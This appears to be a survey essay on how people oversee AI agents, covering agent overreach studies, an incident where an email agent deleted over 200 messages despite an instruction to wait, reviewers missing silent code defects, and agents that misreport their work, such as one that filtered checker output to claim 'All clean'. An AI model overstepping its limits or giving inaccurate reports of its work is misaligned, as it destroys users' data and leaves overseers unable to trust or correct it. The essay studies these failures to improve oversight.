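Models sometimes miss an ambiguity, but they also often fail to ask for clarification when they are able to recognise one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered those questions when simply asked them. The models asked for clarification even less often when given background documents. An agent that has read many files may therefore be especially likely to proceed on its own interpretation.

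Asking more questions does not necessarily produce better work. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), seeking clarification reduced wrong assumptions from an average of 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation on one set of ambiguous questions. But conversations took 4.2 turns instead of 1.9, the models often repeated themselves, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a better result for programming tasks. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

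Both experiments used simulated users, who don't get tired or annoyed. A real person who has answered four poor questions may answer the fifth carelessly, as can happen with permission prompts.

### Requirements the user does not know about

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The owner has not read the logs, so she would approve the module, and if the agent asked whether she had other requirements, she would probably say no.

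In a study of 100 real coding sessions, 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users added many of these requirements in later messages, and the agent could have inferred about half of the useful additions from the project.

They then built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the files or by running the software. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with these instructions than with complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest loss, at 53 points. The gap did not close when a simulated user reported problems and the agent could try again, up to four submissions in all, or when the agent planned first.

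The comparison shows how much a complete specification would help, but the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote theirs. The shop owner can't write down a requirement she has never heard of. Better instructions help most when the user knows what she wants but hasn't mentioned it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs and look for the rest itself. Models told to do this scored 16 to 34 points higher than when they followed the instruction literally. The risk is that an agent may well also infer that a traveller needs insurance, and buy it. Charging each customer once makes the requested module work properly, while buying insurance spends money on something the user did not request. An agent can reasonably act on the first kind of inference and ask about the second, although real cases will not always fit clearly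 into one kind or the other.

### Limits in writing

Users can also list what the agent must not do. Qu and colleagues tested the effect by giving Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether they included a block headed "Scope of consent". With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, removing the block raised the share of runs with overreach from 3.9% to 15.8%. With GLM-4.6, the share rose from 0% to 17.1%. The benefit was much smaller in a broader set of tasks that also varied the wording, files and other features, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

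The researchers suspect that an agent with such a list stops working out the boundaries for itself and only checks its actions against the text. That works for anything on the list. But if the video editor writes "don't delete current projects", her instruction doesn't protect `old_exports`, and it may imply that the agent can delete it.

An agent can also lose track of a limit that the user stated clearly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta's superintelligence lab, let OpenClaw work on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer.

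Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as expected, before connecting it to her real one. The real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to check first was apparently lost when the agent condensed the conversation. The same risk exists in Claude Code.

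Yue had stated her goal and her limit, and she was qualified to judge each deletion, but she never got the chance because her rule was only a sentence in the conversation. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent could have made its suggestions but not deleted anything. The system in Yan's study likewise enforced the "never" rules whatever the assistant proposed, which is also why they blocked 11 actions that the task required.

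### Showing the agent's assumptions

An agent can state its assumption and carry on, rather than asking a question or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, treats this as a separate response to a vague request. It takes the user less effort than answering a question and gives a reviewer a specific claim to dispute. The video editor might have read past the bare command, but would probably have stopped at "I am assuming that everything in `old_exports` also exists elsewhere." This only works if the agent knows that it is making an assumption.

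A second model can check the first model's work for unstated assumptions. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side chat called Sidecar that reads an agent's work in progress and lists decisions the user never specified. Sixteen people used it while an agent built a web application or generated a video. It helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. It also increased their mental workload, partly because some suggestions were about steps too far ahead.

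Mittal and colleagues propose organising all oversight around the user's "mandate", meaning the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. Before the work starts, a dry run would preview the whole task so that the user could correct the agent's interpretation. During the work, the screen would group actions under the goals they serve, and the user would decide on changes to the terms of the task instead of approving each action. Afterwards, the system would provide evidence such as screenshots, so that the user would not have to rely on the agent's own report.

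The researchers have not tested this design. It would suit a long task better than hundreds of separate prompts would, and it would give a reviewer such as the IT administrator some of the context he lacks. But grouping actions under goals could make overreach look more legitimate. Yan's assistant could have filed the lounge pass under "get to the airport" and the bank transactions under "wrap up trip plans". The dry run seems more promising, because it can prompt the user to state a limit before the agent acts.

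## Checking the finished work of a web-browsing agent

People often give a web-browsing agent a question, do something else while it works, and come back to an answer. They then have to decide whether the answer is right, using a long record of the pages the agent visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies in which a Microsoft Research team tested how well people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

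The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and can also run code and handle files. It proposes a plan before it starts, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and displays a record of its steps, called a trace. The trace includes a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might with an agent working in the background. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times in a year. Participants could edit the plan and try again, but ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

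The sum itself is easy. According to Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* page, children aged three and under get in free and those aged 4 to 12 pay a reduced price, so each visit takes two adult tickets and one youth ticket. If an adult ticket costs *a*, a youth ticket *y* and the pass *p*, then over four visits

saving = 8*a* + 4*y* − *p*

Each dollar of error in the youth price changes the answer by four dollars. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

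The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents can claim a different price by ticking a box. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Ticket prices also vary by day, and Seattle Aquarium encourages visitors on its *Plan Ahead Pricing* page to save by booking early. The family could also choose between passes. Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page currently lists a family pass at $249 and a $199 pass for two adults plus one free guest per visit, which would be enough if the five-year-old came as the guest.

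Suppose an adult ticket costs $40 and a youth ticket $30, and residents pay $5 less for each:

| Basis of the calculation | Saving |
|---|---|
| Correct prices, non-residents, family pass | $191 |
| Youth price guessed at $20 | $151 |
| Washington residents | $131 |
| Pass for two adults and a guest | $241 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The guessed price makes the answer wrong for any family. The right choice of residency and pass depends on details the user didn't give. None of the four totals looks odd enough to make a reviewer suspicious.

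Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. They found the traces long and repetitive. The other two tasks went better, but five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled through the appetizer section. One of nine pizza orders was wrong. Its trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

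### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* version explained the answer in a short text, with key phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. For a museum pass, one assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

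Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers using these summaries. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

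The specification did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements. Each summary also came with its own three questions, and some questions may have been harder than others. Participants could say that they had insufficient information. The researchers accepted that response as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries, which may have raised the citation score.

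People using the specification also took the longest and turned to the full trace most often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from the extra checking. Participants ranked the specification slightly ahead of the citations as their favourite, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the full trace first on average.

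### Why a sensible process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. This happened most when participants could see the flowchart, but that comparison is uncertain because the questions differed.

A summary shows which steps the agent took, but not whether it carried them out correctly. A flowchart for the aquarium task might show the agent opening the ticket page, finding the prices, looking up the pass, multiplying and subtracting. The chart could look almost the same if the agent had guessed the youth price instead of finding it.

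Suppose a sensible-looking process accompanies 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A reviewer who begins with an even chance that the answer is right should then move only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

Seeing the agent's process is more useful when the agent has skipped a step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant saw that it had never checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children, and correctly rejected its answer. Participants also found it hard to work without seeing the process at all, and some complained that the specification was too detached from what the agent had done.

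Some participants trusted wrong answers because the summary included evidence. A link to a screenshot lets a reviewer check a particular claim, as the ledger's links from a stated consequence to log entries do, but it cannot show what the agent overlooked. The agent was asked which gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park had classes before 7 a.m., and it answered that there were none, when there were three. A reviewer would have to search for those gyms to discover the mistake. Participants wanted the display to include sources the agent had not consulted and information it had looked for but not found.

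Mittal and colleagues propose grouping an agent's actions under goals. This would make a long trace easier to follow, but a tidy hierarchy can also hide a badly executed step.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Reviewers could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if completed, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted.

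Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
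| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Reviewers caught 54% of the wrong answers with both interfaces. Their correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 with the new interface, only because nobody using it rejected a right answer.

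With the ordinary trace, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence in an accepted answer was a reason to check it again. With the new interface this difference disappeared, and people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

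Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so the catch rate in casual use could be lower than 54%.

### Reading the effect sizes

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / *s*

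Here *s* is the typical spread of the scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples. For confidence when people missed an error, *s* is about 1.34 and *J* about 0.96, so *g* is 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34, or about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the scores followed a bell curve and we picked one missed error at random from each interface, there would be about a 73% chance that the reviewer using the new interface was more confident than the one using the ordinary trace.

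People took less time to catch an error (an effect of −0.65). The effect on overall accuracy was 0.18.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. The interval for time, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. Both calculations also treat the two sets of judgements as independent, although the same 12 people made both.

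The equal catch rates don't prove that the interface makes no difference, because with only 24 wrong answers per interface, the true catch rate could plausibly have risen or fallen by as much as 28 percentage points. The study is good evidence that reviewers can feel surer without catching more errors, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The agents also ran on older models, GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may not be easier to spot.

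### When the user's standard changes

In the first study, the researchers adjusted their marking when participants changed what they wanted. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Some added food to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for the results in a different format. When a restaurant's website failed, one person asked for a comparison of several vendors instead.

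The three participants who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day each wanted to use a different price, either the average, the highest or the weekend price. Users who don't know that prices vary can't say in advance which one to use. A specification fixed before the work starts will leave that choice open or settle it arbitrarily, and users may not learn that there was a choice until they see the results.

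This is why the researchers separated requirements, which a user can set beforehand, from assumptions, which emerge during the work. Participants wanted to edit both and have the agent redo the affected steps. If they could, it would help to keep the original requirement visible beside the new one. Otherwise a later reviewer could not tell whether the user had decided five recipes were enough or had not noticed that one was missing.

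Without guidance, the agent tended to make whichever assumption the website made easiest. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when using the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all its prices on one page. On the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they lived elsewhere. The test questions had a similar bias, since the official answer usually followed the easiest path. In the last study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them for their own use.

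A catch rate therefore depends on who decides what counts as an error. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors monitoring an AI assistant, argues that measuring error detection requires a fixed standard, and that for value judgements people have to choose the standard rather than discover it. The tuna recipes fail the instruction to find "all" of them but satisfy the person who asked. The guessed youth price is different, because a false price is an error however the user prefers to spend a day out.

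### Can approving the plan prevent these errors?

Many assumptions could in principle come up before the agent starts. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* planned with an agent partly to identify requirements early. But people also have to notice a plan's flaws.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six initial plans were flawed.

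One task called for two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step, as the participants' tutorial had explained. Without editing, the plan failed every time, yet 80 to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it to work. Editing raised the success rate only to between 10 and 13%.

Editing also damaged good plans. In an alarm-setting task, the initial plan was correct, and the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan but not correct the actions, it succeeded 75% of the time. Across all six tasks, the plans became slightly worse on average. Participants' trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time, whether or not they could edit it.

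That measure of trust is somewhat harsh. It counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake because at least one step did not match the action the task required, even though the assistant completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. The currency task is a clearer case of people trusting a plan that could not work. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' orderly structure made them persuasive, much as a reasonable process did in the Magentic-UI studies.

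Of 717 task runs with a high-quality plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. When planning a trip to Japan, the assistant often followed a correct plan but chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated model, so these success rates don't indicate how well current agents perform. The findings about participants' behaviour are more likely to still apply. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so active involvement did not mean that they could find the flaws. Similarly, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but this does not necessarily mean that they can find the flaws.

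### Fewer problems or better corrections

Planning may still help by changing what the agent does. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting the problems that still occurred.

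The two effects combine as follows:

uncorrected problems = problems that occur × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose 40 problems occur in 100 tasks and people correct 30% of them, leaving 28. If planning halves the number of problems and people still correct 30%, only 14 remain, even though reviewers are no better at spotting problems. Plan approval could therefore be useful even if people often trust flawed plans, as they did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

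Chen and colleagues found through interviews and comments that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Watching the agent more closely may not help them recognise these moments. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed as they tried to follow the agent's written plan and its live actions at once.

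A more selective approach is for the agent to ask for confirmation at a few intermediate points. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred this to a single check at the end, because an early mistake can affect every later step and force a restart. In the aquarium task, the agent had a good time to ask when it failed to find the youth price. It could have reported this and asked whether to keep looking before it included a guess in a plausible total.

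## Code that passes its tests but misses a requirement

A reviewer had to go back to the ticket pages to check the aquarium total. Programs are easier to check in one respect, because a person can run them and see what happens. Programmers do this routinely with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many projects run their tests automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, so a reviewer often knows that a change has passed before reading it.

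Passing tests is a proxy for the owner's goal, which is code that behaves properly on everything its users will enter. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, so code can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. A machine-checked proof, by contrast, can cover every possible input.

### A refund that the tests leave out

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well programmers notice such failures. In one of their tasks, a coding agent had to write a function that works out what each member of a business owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges don't count. In the faulty version, the agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them:

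correct total = approved charges − refunds

faulty total = approved charges

The two totals are the same for every member who has never had a refund. Suppose a programmer tries three inputs:

| Input | Correct total | Faulty total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Only the last input exposes the fault. A programmer could add a hundred more tests without refunds and learn nothing about it.

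### Thirty-six programmers and six tasks

All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version of the code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two (it passed the automatic checks despite a defect) and visibly failing in two (it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem). Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

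Correct code and silently defective code both passed the checks, so passing did not help anyone tell them apart. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
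| Merge overlapping class times | Joined classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
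| Total members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The billing defect was the easiest to find, perhaps because refunds are one of the three things the task is about. The class-time defect appears only when one class ends at the exact moment another begins, so it is easier to overlook. The overall 39% figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants' confidence hardly varied between tasks, so it was little help in predicting which code was likely to be wrong.

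### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did try to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks, such as reading the code or trying another input. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts account for all 43 failures:

| How the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required ones | 6 |
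| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check aimed at the wrong risk | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, but misread | 5 |
| Defect recognised, but not fixed | 4 |

In the billing task, asking the agent to "check" its code is too general to target a particular risk. Testing a cancelled charge is more specific but covers the wrong risk, since the faulty code handles cancellations correctly. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the fault by returning $50, but the programmer must still recognise that this answer is wrong.

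In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. One ran the tests and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another, on a different task, noticed that the supplied example didn't cover upper and lower case, and "when I tested that requirement myself, it failed". Participants who produced evidence of a defect understood it in 30 of 35 cases. The hard part was thinking of the right thing to test. A display showing that no test included a refund might help more than another green tick, though the researchers did not try this.

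A reviewer who can send work back doesn't need to know how to fix it, so we can also count the four defects that participants recognised but did not fix. This raises the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

### Skill, time and thoroughness

More skilled programmers resolved considerably more silent defects. Participants rated their own Python ability, and beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent defects to find, so the beginners succeeded in roughly two of 12 attempts and the advanced programmers in eight of 14. People who regularly delegated long tasks to AI agents were no better at finding the defects, so practice at delegating may not teach someone how to check the result.

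Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time may well help, but by less than this difference suggests, because participants who found a defect then had to fix it. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could therefore mistake careful work for idleness.

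Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each solution. These ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Even so, a reviewer who feels they checked less thoroughly than usual has a reason to check again.

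After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their average confidence barely changed. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they didn't check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

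### The brief effect of a visible failure

Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A failure seems to have made people more alert, and a single success seems to have reassured them.

The evidence for this is thin. Six people produced all 11 cases in the second group, and one more success would have doubled its rate. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Participants caught about two in five silent defects both before and after a visible failure, so seeing a failure did not make them better reviewers overall. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a reliable agent, because most of the agent's mistakes will follow a run of successes.

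### When the agent also writes the tests

In the experiment, the researchers wrote the automatic checks, but in ordinary work an agent often writes both the code and its tests, so it can make the same mistake in both. If the agent wrongly leaves refunds out of a total, it may write a test that expects a total of $50 after a $50 purchase has been fully refunded. Code with the same mistake will pass that test, and the reviewer can find the error only by checking whether the test itself is correct.

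People do not seem to be very good at noticing when code misses a requirement. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when the code runs. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

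A program can catch some useless tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes running an agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't be detecting the change the agent was asked to make. But this check would not have exposed the billing defect. A test with one approved charge fails before the agent writes the function and passes afterwards, whether or not the code handles refunds.

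### Would maintainers accept code that passes?

Professional reviewers often know a project far better than participants in an experiment can. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. All the changes in the main analysis had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real software problems.

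The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged (added to the main code), and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not properly fix the problem.

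The maintainers clearly looked beyond the tests, but we can't calculate a catch rate from their decisions. They would have sent back about a third of the human work that their projects had accepted, so some refusals reflect differences in taste. The AI models also had no chance to revise their work, which human contributors normally get. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends against using this benchmark because scores increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

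Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades code changes against requirements that maintainers wrote for their own projects. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero. At the benchmark's publication in October 2026, the best model in Cognition's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Since no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of the model's changes must have met every essential requirement.

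The agent has to infer some of these requirements. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a similar part. An agent that fixes the bug only where it was reported will pass a test for that part, and a reviewer who compares the change with the request may be satisfied.

Other requirements matter only when someone later changes the code. In one task that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent had to send all warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen shows the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the difference. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of this one will go to the new place. A maintainer can see this problem because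 she knows why the project wanted the function.

Reviewers also say they want more than a passing test. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with code review experience. Of the 200 who described a meaningful change in their habits since AI-written code became common, 62.5% had begun to check more actively, for instance by running the code themselves. One said that AI-written changes "often look right, pass tests and CI but fails on edge cases" (CI is continuous integration). Asked separately about communication, 37.9% of those who gave a substantive answer said they had to reconstruct the intent or context behind a change. They could often infer a human author's reasoning, but there might be nobody who could explain an AI-written change.

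### Twice the output with thinner review

What reviewers do, according to records, is less encouraging than what they say in surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes each month as in early 2025.

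The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by using automated review:

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. This is what we would expect if reviewers had less time for each change, but it does not prove that they paid less attention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

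The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%, so reviewers seem to be commenting less on all code.

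Acceptance alone is also weak evidence of close review. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, and found that projects merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from a code-checking program, often while removing old ones. Projects accepted some changes that triggered security warnings, with no visible discussion of security.

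Human review can still prevent serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, during which a maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent.

### What a steady revert rate shows

At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones (reverts) did not rise, and even fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. It would be natural to conclude that review was still working, but a revert happens only after several other things have happened:

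revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of defects that review misses × share of missed defects that lead to a revert

Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect, reviewers miss half of the defects, and 40% of the missed defects lead to a revert. Of 1,000 changes, 100 are defective, reviewers miss 50, and developers revert 20, so the revert rate is 2%. Now suppose the number of changes doubles, reviewers miss 80% of defects, and only 25% of the missed defects lead to a revert. Of 2,000 changes, 200 are defective, reviewers miss 160, and developers revert 40. The revert rate is still 2%, but reviewers miss more than three times as many defects.

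The last share could fall because fewer people read the code, so defects may take longer to notice, or because developers correct a defect with a new change instead of reversing the old one. The refund error is a likely example of both, since it would surface only when a member complained, and the repair is small. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

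The revert rate could also have stayed steady because AI wrote code with fewer defects, or because automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. In either case, the rate would reflect the whole process rather than the quality of human review. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and say they cannot rule out some harm.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch defects by planting harmless test changes with known defects, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. It could also ask its most skilled developers to re-examine a random sample of merged code, but this would undercount the defects, because those developers might not think of refunds either.

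## Agents' reports on their own work

Most agents end a session with a self-report, a message describing what they did and what resulted. A reviewer who has no time to read a change closely will often rely on this report. If it is incomplete or wrong, the reviewer may have no reason to look further.

### Three records of one session

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares an agent's self-report with two other records of the session, the plan the agent stated in prose or as a task list and the log of its tool calls. The model writes both the plan and the report, but the harness logs each call as it executes it. An agent can therefore report a test run that never happened, but the log will contain no call for it.

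The agent still has some influence over the log, because it chooses the commands. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The line it kept showed that the checker had run on 236 files. The checker can print that line even when it finds problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

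### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects, containing 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model to break each report into separate claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their first measure is

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit a program and run its tests. It reads two files, edits the program, reads another file and edits the program again, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the program and ran the tests. The first claim matches one of the edits and the second matches nothing, so the report leaves out four of the five actions and omission is 0.8.

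In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log, its lists averaged 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering roughly a fifth of the log.

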